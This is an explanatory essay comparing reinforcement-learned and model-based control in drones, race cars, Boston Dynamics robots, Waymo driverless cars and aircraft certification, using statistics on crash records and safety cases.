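Researchers who develop a learned controller often compare it with a classical one they have spent less effort on. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, found three common ways in which such comparisons favoured RL. The learned policy was optimized for the score used in the test, while the classical controller was tuned by hand. The learned policy was also trained on the test task, whereas the classical controller was often tuned for hovering. Finally, the learned policy often received information about the upcoming part of the planned path, which the classical controller was designed to use but did not get.

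They removed all three differences in a simulation where a drone had to follow a smoothly curving path. The classical controller was a geometric controller, a set of formulas that engineers derive from the drone's equations of motion. A program tuned its eight parameters using the same reward that trained the neural network. Both controllers received the next ten points of the path.

The gap became small. On an ordinary drone, the network scored 14.2 out of 15 and the geometric controller 13.4. On a drone with a rigid arm, where the tip of the arm had to follow the path, the geometric controller scored slightly higher, 13.8 to 13.6. Both kinds of controller did much better when given the upcoming path. Without it, the network's score on the drone with the arm fell to 11.6.

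The network corrected large errors faster, but the geometric controller eventually got closer to the path. When the drone had about 0.8 seconds to catch a ball, it caught 65% with the network and 30% with the geometric controller. With two seconds, it caught nearly all of them with either controller.

Kunapuli and colleagues also tested both controllers with motors that took time to respond and had limited power. A network trained without these effects scored only 2.9, while a geometric controller tuned without them scored 12.7. A network trained with them scored 13.1, the highest of all. In Song's experiments, the learned policy had handled effects missing from its model best, so neither kind of controller is always more robust, and the result depends on what is missing and what the controller has learned to rely on.

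This study does not overturn Song's. It used a geometric controller instead of MPC, ran entirely in simulation, and tested path following, so both controllers started with the same readable plan. If anything, it fits Song's finding that RL has little advantage when it has to track a plan. Song's team also had good reason to treat contouring control fairly, since Romero had helped develop it.

Other work supports this. *Simultaneous learning of state-to-state minimum-time planning and control* (2025) reports that a learned policy that did its own planning performed clearly worse than MPC following a planned trajectory. The policy had to learn both to hover and to fly fast over long distances, and it learned a slower style of flight that suited both. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) proposes tuning an MPC controller first to find out whether a problem needs RL, and uses the same cost function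 to tune the MPC and train the policy.

### Cars at the limit of grip

Tests with small race cars have produced similar results. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) rewarded a policy for progress along a 17 m track and took away a point whenever the car left it. The policy's fastest lap was 0.078 seconds faster than MPC's and 0.286 seconds faster than that of a driver who had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship. In earlier tests on real cars, optimal control had consistently outperformed RL.

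Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, used racing to teach a policy to regain control of a skidding car. The policy first learned to race, and in the process learned to drift as the fastest way round corners. The researchers then trained it further with a new reward that gave 100 points for recovering, deducted 50 for leaving the lane, and deducted a small amount for each step taken. The policy recovered from 109 of 294 simulated skids, some of which were too severe for any of the controllers. A simple path-following controller recovered from 38, and MPC from 43.

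This comparison has some of the faults that Kunapuli and colleagues describe. The MPC used a simpler tyre model than the one used to train the policy, because the full model would have taken too long to compute. Its cost function also penalized sideways motion, which drifting requires. Ilie and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to beat the best MPC that can drift. They treat that question as already answered in favour of RL by earlier racing studies. Krinner's result makes it look less settled, at least for drones.

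Computing time can also decide which controller wins. In *Strategizing at Speed*, Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026) raced drones against each other to compare ordinary contouring control with a planner that also predicts how the opponent will react. The planner did better at moderate speeds but lost its advantage at high speeds because it took too long to compute. They then trained a learned version of the planner that computes faster, and it beat both.

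### Racing outside the laboratory

The learned policy of 2023 also beat three professional human pilots, but it used motion-capture cameras to measure its position. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi that allowed no such help. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone used one camera and its own motion sensors, flew at up to 100 km/h, and knocked out three human world champions. In the final, neither the drone nor the human pilot recorded a finishing time. The drone's policy had only three layers of 64 units and controlled the motors directly, 500 times a second.

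The policy was opaque, but engineers could read the estimate of the drone's position and speed that it received as its only input. One network picked out the gates in the camera image, and a separate program combined this with a model of the drone to produce the estimate. The team also used the estimate to correct for crashes, which often knocked the camera slightly out of line. After a crash or repair, they flew the drone with one of their safer policies, used the estimated positions to work out where the gates should have appeared in each image, and adjusted the assumed camera angle until the two matched. The estimate did not restrict where the policy could steer the drone, which may be why relying on it did not stop the drone from winning.

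The team trained several policies, and the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable completed 88% of its 43 flights, though most of the failures came from hardware or work still in progress. In simulation, all the policies succeeded about 90% of the time. The simulation predicted real lap times well but was worse at predicting crashes, because it did not properly model errors in the position estimate.

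Racing policies can also have a narrow operating range. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), earlier policies for tracks with obstacles either learned one track too closely or, after too much randomization, flew badly everywhere. Both kinds had low success rates and did poorly in real places they had not seen.

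## Spot: learning added to a model-based product

Boston Dynamics, which was known for model-based control, sells a four-legged robot called Spot to factories and mines, where a fall can damage the robot or hold up an inspection until somebody comes to help. In 2024 the company added a learned policy to Spot's walking software and kept a model-based controller underneath it.

Marc Raibert, the company's founder, had been building legged robots since the early 1980s. The first ones hopped on a single leg, and he describes their controller in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert*. One part estimated the height of each hop and added energy if needed. Another set where the foot would land, and a third applied a torque at the hip during each landing to keep the body upright. Spot and Atlas, the company's humanoid, needed far more complicated controllers, but engineers still worked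 them out from physics. MIT EECS's *3 Questions*, an interview about the Mini-Cheetah, calls the company's earlier running controllers "analytically designed".

### Dozens of plans and one score

MPC is good at calculating how hard each foot should push when the schedule of which feet will be on the ground is already set. Choosing that schedule is harder, because four feet, each either on the ground or in the air, give 16 combinations at any moment. Dividing the next second into ten moments gives 16¹⁰ possible sequences, about a trillion, although most would be useless.

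Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how Spot dealt with this. The robot ran dozens of MPC controllers side by side, each with its own sequence of steps suited to the robot's state and the terrain. A scoring rule rated each result, and the robot followed the one with the highest score. This took less than a millisecond. Raibert told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Spot looks only a second or two ahead. Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls with this controller.

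The company gives two reasons for changing it. Running so many controllers at once used a lot of the robot's computing power, which took time and energy. When engineers changed the scoring rule to prevent one kind of fall, they also risked making the robot perform worse in other situations.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the rule scores each plan as

progress − *w* × (slip risk)

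where *w* is a weight the engineers choose. Spot has to step over the greasy edge of a container, where long steps make it slip, and it also has to climb stairs, where short steps land on the edges.

| Situation | Plan | Progress | Slip risk | Score with *w* = 1 | Score with *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Long steps | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Container | Short steps | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
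| Stairs | Long steps | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Stairs | Short steps | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With *w* = 1, the robot takes long steps in both places and slips at the container. Raising *w* to 2 stops the slipping but makes the robot stumble on the stairs. No value works in both places, because the container needs a *w* above 1.5 and the stairs need one below 1.2. The engineers would have to add another term to the rule and then check its effect everywhere else Spot walks.

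This reverses the part of the objection about repair. Boston Dynamics describes its model-based systems as "intuitive, debuggable", so its engineers could presumably find out why Spot had taken a bad step. But they couldn't easily tell how a repair would affect all the other situations in which the robot used the same rule. The Sussex group had made a similar complaint about hand-designed controllers in 1992.

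This doesn't prove that Spot needed a neural network. Krinner and colleagues had a program tune the readable weights of their drone controller over hundreds of simulated trials, and Boston Dynamics could in principle have tuned Spot's scoring rule over all its test scenarios at once. That might have made repairs safer, but Spot would still have had to run dozens of controllers.

### What the policy took over

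Boston Dynamics calls the new design a hybrid of RL and MPC. The model-based controller still handles the part of walking it does well, while the policy handles "the part of the strategy that is harder to program". Spot no longer needs to run several MPC controllers in parallel. This suggests that the policy now determines how the robot should step, which the scoring rule used to do by selecting the best-scoring controller, and that a single MPC controller works out how to carry out those steps.

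*RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (Patrizi, Rizzardo et al., 2026) describes a research system with an explicit split of this kind. A learned policy sends gait and navigation commands to an MPC controller, so the controller doesn't have to search through possible timings for each foot's contact with the ground. The policy learned these timings by trial and error in simulation, with few reward terms and little tuning.

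The 2024 hybrid for ANYmal roughly reversed Spot's division of work, using a model-based planner for the footholds and a learned policy for the legs. On Spot, an engineer can inspect the motion the MPC predicted for a step but may not be able to explain why the policy selected that step.

Keeping the MPC also limits what the robot can do. Boston Dynamics says the hybrid largely inherits the model's limitations, and that it is testing different designs for situations that badly violate the model's assumptions. One design combines a learned policy with a model-based controller that doesn't assume a regular gait. With it, the robot climbed boxes more than 70 cm high.

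### From simulation to the customer

Boston Dynamics trained the policy in more than a million simulations with random stair dimensions, terrain roughness and ground friction. It rewarded the policy for following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. This kind of training improves the average result, so the company still had to find out whether the policy would do better on real robots.

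Engineers began with benchmarks in simulation. In one, they could lower the friction until they found the slipperiest floor the robot could reliably cross. The policy had to improve on the old controller in particular scenarios and match it in hundreds of others. These checks are needed because retraining can change every weight in the network and so damage a behaviour that used to work. Changing the scoring rule can do the same.

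The company then ran the policy on its fleet of test Spots. Together, these robots walk for more than 2,000 hours a week, indoors and outdoors, on different stairs and floors, and in simulated weather. A dashboard tracks their performance, and engineers review the logs.

That is plenty of time to see falls that happen every few hundred hours, but comparing two good controllers takes longer. Suppose a robot falls every 300 hours on average with one controller and every 400 with the other. In a week, the fleet would have about seven falls with the first and five with the second, and chance can easily change either count by two or three. After ten weeks the expected counts are 67 and 50, and chance typically changes each by about eight, so the difference begins to look real. A hazard that robots meet once in 10,000 hours would occur only about twice in those ten weeks. Engineers can run many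 more trials in simulation, but only of hazards that somebody has thought to include.

Boston Dynamics released the policy to customers after running it for thousands of hours in simulation and on real robots. The company reports that Spot became less likely to fall, even on very slippery or irregular ground, both in the test fleet and in customers' use. It gives no new figure for the time between falls, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

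### Retraining in place of debugging

When Spot falls, Boston Dynamics engineers recreate the fall in the simulator, add it to the training set or the evaluation set, and retrain the policy. This is much like ordinary debugging, in which a programmer reproduces the fault, finds and changes the lines that cause it, and runs tests to check that nothing else has broken, except that the engineers don't search for faulty lines.

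Engineers still have to find out enough about the floor, the load and the robot to reproduce the fall in simulation. If the robot slipped on oil and they simulate a loose stone, they will train the policy on the wrong hazard.

It also matters whether engineers use a fall for training or evaluation. If they train on every known fall, a good score on those falls may only mean that the policy has learned those particular cases. Testing on falls kept out of training can show whether the training also helps in cases the policy has not practised.

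Retraining works only for falls that engineers can reproduce in a physics simulation, and the company says it protects against "failure modes we've already seen". Correcting a wrong sign in a formula can sometimes do more, because it fixes every case the formula covers, including ones nobody has encountered. The old scoring rule offered less of this advantage, since a change that was right for one situation could be wrong for another.

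Boston Dynamics already relied heavily on trial and error before it used RL. Raibert recalls that Atlas needed 109 tries over about six weeks to climb the three large steps shown in one video, and then succeeded most of the time. Engineers reprogrammed the robot along the way, which Raibert describes as robot learning with people in the loop. So even with model-based control, the company's confidence in its robots came partly from testing.

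### Direct control of the joints

Boston Dynamics also lets researchers replace Spot's walking controller completely. Its *RL Researcher Kit* includes a simulator and a licence to command the joints directly. NVIDIA, which helped develop the kit, says a walking policy takes about four hours to train on a single graphics card. The first customer was the AI Institute, a research organization led by Raibert and later renamed the RAI Institute.

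There, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, trained the first fully learned policy to run on the robot. Fifty times a second, the network gives a number *a* for each of the twelve joints. A fixed formula turns it into a torque:

*τ* = 60 (0.2*a* + *q*₀ − *q*) − 1.5 *q′*

where *q* is the joint's angle, *q*₀ its default angle, and *q′* its speed. If the joint is at rest at its default angle, *a* = 1 calls for 12 newton-metres. The formula acts like a spring and a damper, and it has no model of the robot's body or the ground.

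With this policy, Spot ran at 5.2 m/s on a running track, compared with a top speed of 1.6 m/s for the standard controller. This isn't a fair comparison of learning and MPC, because 1.6 m/s is the specified top speed of a commercial product, and its makers may have had good reasons to limit its speed.

The team reached that speed by correcting the simulator and retraining the policy. An earlier version of the policy reached only about 3.8 m/s. The researchers noticed that the real motors produced less torque than expected, the legs swung forward too slowly, and the joints overshot their targets. They suspected that the simulator had the wrong joint friction and torque limits. So they recorded the real robot and used an evolutionary search to adjust eight numbers in the simulator until the simulated joints moved in a similar way overall. The search ran for 100 rounds of ten candidates each.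 After they retrained the policy once with the new numbers and minor changes to the reward weights, the robot reached 5.2 m/s.

The researchers could read and check these eight numbers. For example, the search gave the knees more than twenty times as much friction as the hips, which matched the team's expectation that the knees would have more because they use a screw mechanism. The researchers repaired an opaque policy by correcting a readable model of the robot, as an engineer would repair an MPC controller. They could also tell that the legs still swung too slowly because the simulator left out limits on the robot's power supply.

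As with ANYmal, much of the design work went into the reward, which had sixteen terms, only three of them about the commanded motion.

### Atlas

Raibert was enthusiastic about learning but didn't think it had overtaken MPC. About a year after ChatGPT appeared, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the most impressive robot performances still mostly used "traditional controls", and that Atlas's public performances did too. But he also called some of Boston Dynamics' new work on learning "really incredible" and expected "a mating of the two". By then the AI Institute had chosen Marco Hutter, whose laboratory at ETH Zurich had trained ANYmal, to lead its Zurich office.

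In February 2025, Boston Dynamics (2025) announced a partnership with the RAI Institute to train Atlas by RL. The partners planned to work on running, opening doors while walking, and moving heavy objects with the whole body. Raibert said the work would add to the robot's skills and streamline the production of new ones. The following month, the RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) reported that each new manoeuvre used data from about 150 million simulator runs. The policy followed recorded human movements adapted to the robot's body and worked on the real Atlas without further training.

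By May 2026 Atlas could squat, pick up a small fridge and carry it across a room. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi explain in *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work* that they began with an animation of the movement. They rewarded the policy for staying close to the animation and keeping the fridge in the right position in the robot's grippers. Atlas practised for millions of simulated hours while the simulator pushed and pulled on the robot and the fridge, and varied the fridge's weight, the friction of the floor and the strength of the motors. The policy learned to adjust to the fridge by sensing the robot's joints and body, without relying on cameras.

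The engineers specified the goal of the task and used the animation to show Atlas how to move. They left the policy to determine the forces and corrections, which depend on how the fridge settles against the robot's arms and chest.

The policy was trained with loads of 50 to 70 pounds, but the real robot also carried a fridge weighing more than 100 pounds, with loose objects shifting inside. The policy therefore worked beyond its training range, but the lift doesn't show the heaviest load it can handle. An engineer who wanted the robot to carry 130 pounds would have to test it.

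The engineers had also made Atlas easier to simulate. Its body uses only two types of actuator, both rotary, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that a behaviour that looks good in simulation generally looks good on the robot. ANYmal's springy joints had been so hard to model that the team in Zurich used a neural network to simulate them. Atlas's engineers could put their understanding of the robot into the simulator, even though they couldn't interpret the policy trained in it.

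In November 2026 Boston Dynamics put wheels on Atlas as an experiment. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reports that the robot landed the spinning jump on its first attempt. Andy Wu, a controls engineer, said training had let it roll on its wheels during a sideways dash. But the motors still used classical model-based control, according to Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026).

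### Which parts are learned in 2026

| Robot | Learned | Model-based or written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Spot as sold | Policy for the harder part of the walking strategy | MPC that carries out the movement |
| Spot with the research kit | Policy that sets a target for every joint | Formula that turns targets into torques |
| Atlas, whole-body movements | Policy that follows a reference movement and adapts to disturbances | The animation, where engineers use one, and motor control in the wheeled experiment |

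(Atlas also has policies trained from human demonstrations, which Boston Dynamics developed with the Toyota Research Institute.)

The entry for the commercial Spot is based mainly on Boston Dynamics' 2024 description. A 2026 job advertisement suggests that the robot still combines learned and model-based control. The company seeks an engineer to train policies that work closely with Spot's existing control software, and to tune the low-level and whole-body controllers that connect to those policies. Whole-body control usually means calculating joint torques from a model of the robot.

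Marco da Silva, who runs the Spot business, says in *Robot, Teach Thyself!* (Communications of the ACM) that reinforcement learning moves robot locomotion away from "detailed strategies in code and empirical tuning". That description fits the fully learned research policies better than the Spot that customers buy, which still uses a controller that engineers derived from a model.

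## Driverless cars: accident records in place of explanations

Boston Dynamics could compare two versions of Spot's controller within weeks because its robots fell every few hundred hours. Fatal car crashes are far rarer. About 1.1 people die in the United States for every 100 million miles driven, so a company must drive an enormous distance to show by its record alone that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has now driven far enough for such comparisons to be meaningful, and its record is good. California nevertheless barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 because they kept entering lanes closed for construction.

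### Separate modules, or one network

A driverless car's controller uses data from cameras and often from radar and laser scanners. In a modular design, a perception module finds the lanes and objects, a prediction module estimates where other road users will go, and a planning module chooses a path. Each module may contain a neural network, but the modules pass on named quantities, such as the position of a traffic cone. So after a mistake, an engineer can check whether the car failed to detect the cone or detected it and drove on anyway.

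An end-to-end design uses one network to turn camera images into steering commands. Training adjusts the whole network to improve the final result, so nobody has to decide what perception should pass to planning, but the stages in between become opaque.

NVIDIA built an early end-to-end system, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). A network with about 250,000 adjustable numbers learned to steer by imitating human drivers. Training reduced the average of

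(*s* − *ŝ*)²

where *s* is the human's steering command and *ŝ* the network's, each expressed as one divided by the radius of the turn so that driving straight ahead is zero. Human drivers mostly stay in the middle of the lane, which gave the network few examples of getting back there. The team therefore added pictures from cameras to the left and right, and labelled them with the steering that would return the car to its place within two seconds.

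The researchers reported that the car was autonomous about 98% of the time on typical drives, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. They counted each human takeover as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so 98% means one takeover every five minutes on average.

They later looked for the parts of the image that most affected the steering, and found lane markings, road edges and other cars. When they shifted only those parts sideways, the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. This is decent evidence about what the network steered by on those roads, but an engineer can't tell from it what the network would do at unfamiliar roadworks.

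Tesla now uses one large neural network to turn camera images into driving controls. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, defended this in October 2025 with the example of a large puddle that a car can avoid only by briefly entering the oncoming lane. He thinks such judgements are easier to learn from human driving than to write down as rules, which is the familiar argument that nobody can write the controller by hand. For debugging, engineers can have the network also produce a 3D map of the car's surroundings or a description in words.

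Waymo was long the standard example of a modular design, but in December 2025 it described a large model that it trains end to end. The model still produces explicit descriptions of objects and lanes, which Waymo uses to help check the paths the model proposes. Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, also relies on end-to-end learning. In 2024 it presented LINGO-2, a model that drives and comments on its driving. Wayve acknowledged that it still had to measure how well the comments matched the model's decisions.

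That gap is serious because a plausible comment may not describe what caused the action. If the comment gives a pedestrian as the reason for braking, engineers can delete the pedestrian from the recorded images and see whether the network still brakes. This test can confirm the explanation of a single decision, but engineers can't use it to estimate how often the car will make wrong decisions in the future.

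### How far a car has to drive without a death

Insurers set prices for human drivers by counting accidents, without knowing how the drivers' brains work. Engineers can assess a driverless car the same way, and a short calculation shows how much driving that requires.

Suppose a car fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never fails is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If this is below 5% for some value of *p*, a clean record would be surprising, and it is reasonable to reject that value. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

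*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

Treating each mile as a trial and setting 3/*n* equal to the human rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 273 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, used the slightly more exact rate of 1.09 and got 275 million. That many miles would show only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that its death rate is at most half theirs would take about 550 million. If one death occurs along the way, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the distance needed to show that the car is no worse rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

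The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same, so neither the software nor the driving conditions can change. Waymo had 4,488 cars in November 2026. If each drove 150 miles a day, a figure chosen for illustration, the fleet would need more than 13 months to cover 275 million miles on one version of the software.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo describes a fault in how its cars responded to school buses. The cars had a feature to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With this version, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes wrongly classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, but no collisions.

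The feature had not caused this kind of trouble before, so the miles driven on earlier versions had not revealed the fault. It came from an interaction between prediction and planning of the kind the Sussex group had warned about.

The trials also have to be independent, but every car in a fleet can make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human drivers make most of their mistakes separately.

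### Waymo's 271 million miles

In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of 271 million driverless miles through June. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company counted 841 fewer crashes with injuries than it would expect from human drivers. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185. Chance is a poor explanation for the result, since it might move a count of 185 up or down by about 27, which would put the reduction somewhere between 79% and 85%.

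Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the places where it operates, adjusting for the streets its cars use and for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It counts crashes its cars were involved in, whoever was at fault.

In its own comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found that the overall crash rate was 68% lower for Waymo's robotaxis than for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the results by city.

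| Analysis | What it counted | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Crashes with injuries | 82% |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Crashes (1.28 against 4.06 per million miles) | 68% |
| IIHS, Phoenix only | Crashes | 76% |
| IIHS, Los Angeles only | Crashes | 71% |
| IIHS, San Francisco only | Crashes | 35% |

The two overall figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. An outside body also found a large reduction, which makes it harder to dismiss Waymo's result as self-assessment. But the reduction in San Francisco was half the size of the one in Los Angeles, so a company could raise or lower its average just by moving cars between cities.

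Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. For example, police never hear about many of human drivers' minor crashes, while driverless car companies have to report theirs to the federal government. This problem is smaller for serious crashes, where Waymo reports a 95% reduction.

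It also matters which human drivers the cars are compared with. An average that includes drunk and exhausted people is the right comparison for judging whether the cars make the roads safer today, but a car could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

The record gives strong evidence about injuries, averaged over several years of software, but much weaker evidence about deaths. The total of 271 million miles is close to the 275 million in the calculation above, but that figure applies only if nobody died and the software never changed. Waymo changed its software many times, and its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a group of vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

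### Into the closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its cars began entering closed lanes the following spring, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way.

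These 13 entries come from only three dates, so treating them as independent failures would make the estimated failure rate look more certain than it is. A night without closures on the fleet's routes would also provide almost no evidence about the fault, however many miles the cars drove.

Waymo took its cars off freeways while it looked for the causes, and decided in June to recall the software on 3,871 cars. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a closed lane. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

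The repair did not solve the problem. Waymo's next recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

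On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's reason, that cars kept driving into places where people were working even after the corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five areas. Its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

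Two recalls followed, each covering all 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers writes that Waymo had fixed one fault before it filed the papers and was still working on the other. Waymo kept the cars off freeways as a temporary remedy for the closed-lane fault. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

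### A good average and an unusual scene

Both the 82% reduction and the ban can be justified. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a car meets a closed lane once in 100,000 miles, enters one closure in ten, and injures somebody on one entry in fifty. In 271 million miles the fleet would meet 2,710 closures, enter 271 of them and injure people about five times. Those five crashes would raise the total from 185 to 190 and lower the reduction from 82% to 81.5%. Hardly anyone would notice so small a change in the average, but road workers in the closed lanes would have good reason to object.

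A count of injury crashes leaves out a car's entry into a closed lane unless the car hits someone. The California DMV sensibly acted on the entries, because waiting for enough injuries to compute a reliable rate would have meant letting workers get hurt.

A better record would count each road closure as a trial. By the rule of three, a car would have to encounter 3,000 independent closures without entering any to show that it enters fewer than one in a thousand. Waymo could stage many of these on a test track or in simulation, but somebody would have to think of the awkward arrangements of cones, signs and police cars.

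In the June filing, Waymo says its cars may have entered the construction zones in May because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. These faults need different fixes. Better planning wouldn't help a car that didn't recognize the cones, and better recognition might not help one that recognized them but drove in to avoid something else. Waymo changed both planning and recognition, which was reasonable if both faults had occurred. An explanation of each car's decision might have shown which cars had which fault and whether the autumn incidents had the same causes, neither of which is clear from the filing.

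An explanation that only named the faulty module would have been of limited use, because Waymo needed to know which kinds of closure the repair didn't cover. The Sussex researchers had found a similar gap by analysing their small evolved network, but nobody has shown that engineers can do the same for a network that interprets a whole freeway. Testing the repair against many kinds of closure might have revealed the gap without any explanation.

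The school-bus fault makes a better case for explanation. Waymo noticed that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and in October 2025 its engineers traced the increase to the new prediction method. They then changed the software to prioritize staying put for a school bus over getting out of its way. The software had a named category for blocking a priority vehicle, which presumably made the cause easier to find. With a purely end-to-end network, the engineers might have had to collect examples and retrain, as Boston Dynamics does when Spot falls. The explanation helped the engineers fix the fault, but it came after cars had already passed the buses, so it didn't help them foresee the problem.

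A car can also fail after it recognizes a hazard. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they couldn't safely cross. An engineer who checked only the perception module's output would have found nothing wrong.

### Records, safety cases and mechanisms

Federal regulators in the United States collect crash reports on driverless cars and can require a recall if they find a safety defect, but they don't approve the software before it goes on the road. Waymo left the space for the cause blank in its recall reports on problems with school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, although it explained the school-bus fault elsewhere on the form. So a company can complete a recall without fully explaining the mechanism, as long as it describes the defect and the remedy.

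California requires permits, which gives the state more power to demand evidence. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's permit to carry passengers and its permit for driverless testing. According to Potter, Waymo can return to the freeways only if it shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo could meet this requirement by demonstrating how its cars perform in those situations, without explaining any individual decision.

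A safety case requires more than an accident record. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, describes what such an argument should contain for an autonomous vehicle, and Waymo published its own approach in 2023. A company making a safety case has to state the hazards, explain why it thinks it has controlled each one, and give the evidence. Outsiders can then challenge a particular step, which is hard to do with a single crash rate.

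The June repair shows where such an argument could go wrong. Suppose that information about planned closures fails to keep a car out at one closure in 20, that the car fails to recognize one in 20, and that the rule for slowing down fails at one in 20. If the three failures are independent, all of them happen together at one closure in

20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000

But according to Waymo's filing, the car slows down only when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the strange arrangements of cones that defeat recognition always defeat this detection too, the figure becomes one in 400, and the safety case would have overstated the protection twentyfold.

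To find this mistake, a reviewer has to know what each safeguard depends on, but doesn't have to understand every weight in the network. Asking a car company for this information seems more reasonable than asking for a complete explanation of its network, and more useful than asking for a more precise crash rate. It also partly meets the objectors' demand for analysis, since nobody can establish that two safeguards are independent just by counting miles without a crash.

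A safety case also needs a standard. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets it at the level of a careful and competent human driver, which is more demanding than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. Regulators can still hope to check whether cars meet that standard partly by counting crashes, but for the most serious failures in airliners they require rates too low for any practical amount of testing to confirm.

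## Aircraft: what certification asks of a learned function

Regulators have to approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, so its makers can't first build up an accident record in service, as Waymo did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. The evidence they accept for software consists largely of explanations. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says conventional methods "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design". The objection to opaque controllers has therefore been close to official practice in aviation.

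### A reason for every line of code

Manufacturers usually get airborne software approved by following DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011. Suppose the aircraft must warn its crew if it is below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement down until it is detailed enough to program from, then write the code and tests. They also record which lines of code carry out each requirement and which tests check it.

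A reviewer can follow these links down from the requirements to find any that nobody has programmed or tested, and up from the code to find lines that serve no requirement. Engineers must remove those lines or justify them, for example as code for an optional feature that is switched off on this aircraft. Checking up from the code helps to rule out behaviour that nobody asked for.

Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Three tests do this for the gear warning, which the aircraft should give when it is low with the gear up, but not when it is high with the gear up or low with the gear down. If some code never runs during the tests, either a test is missing or the code has no purpose.

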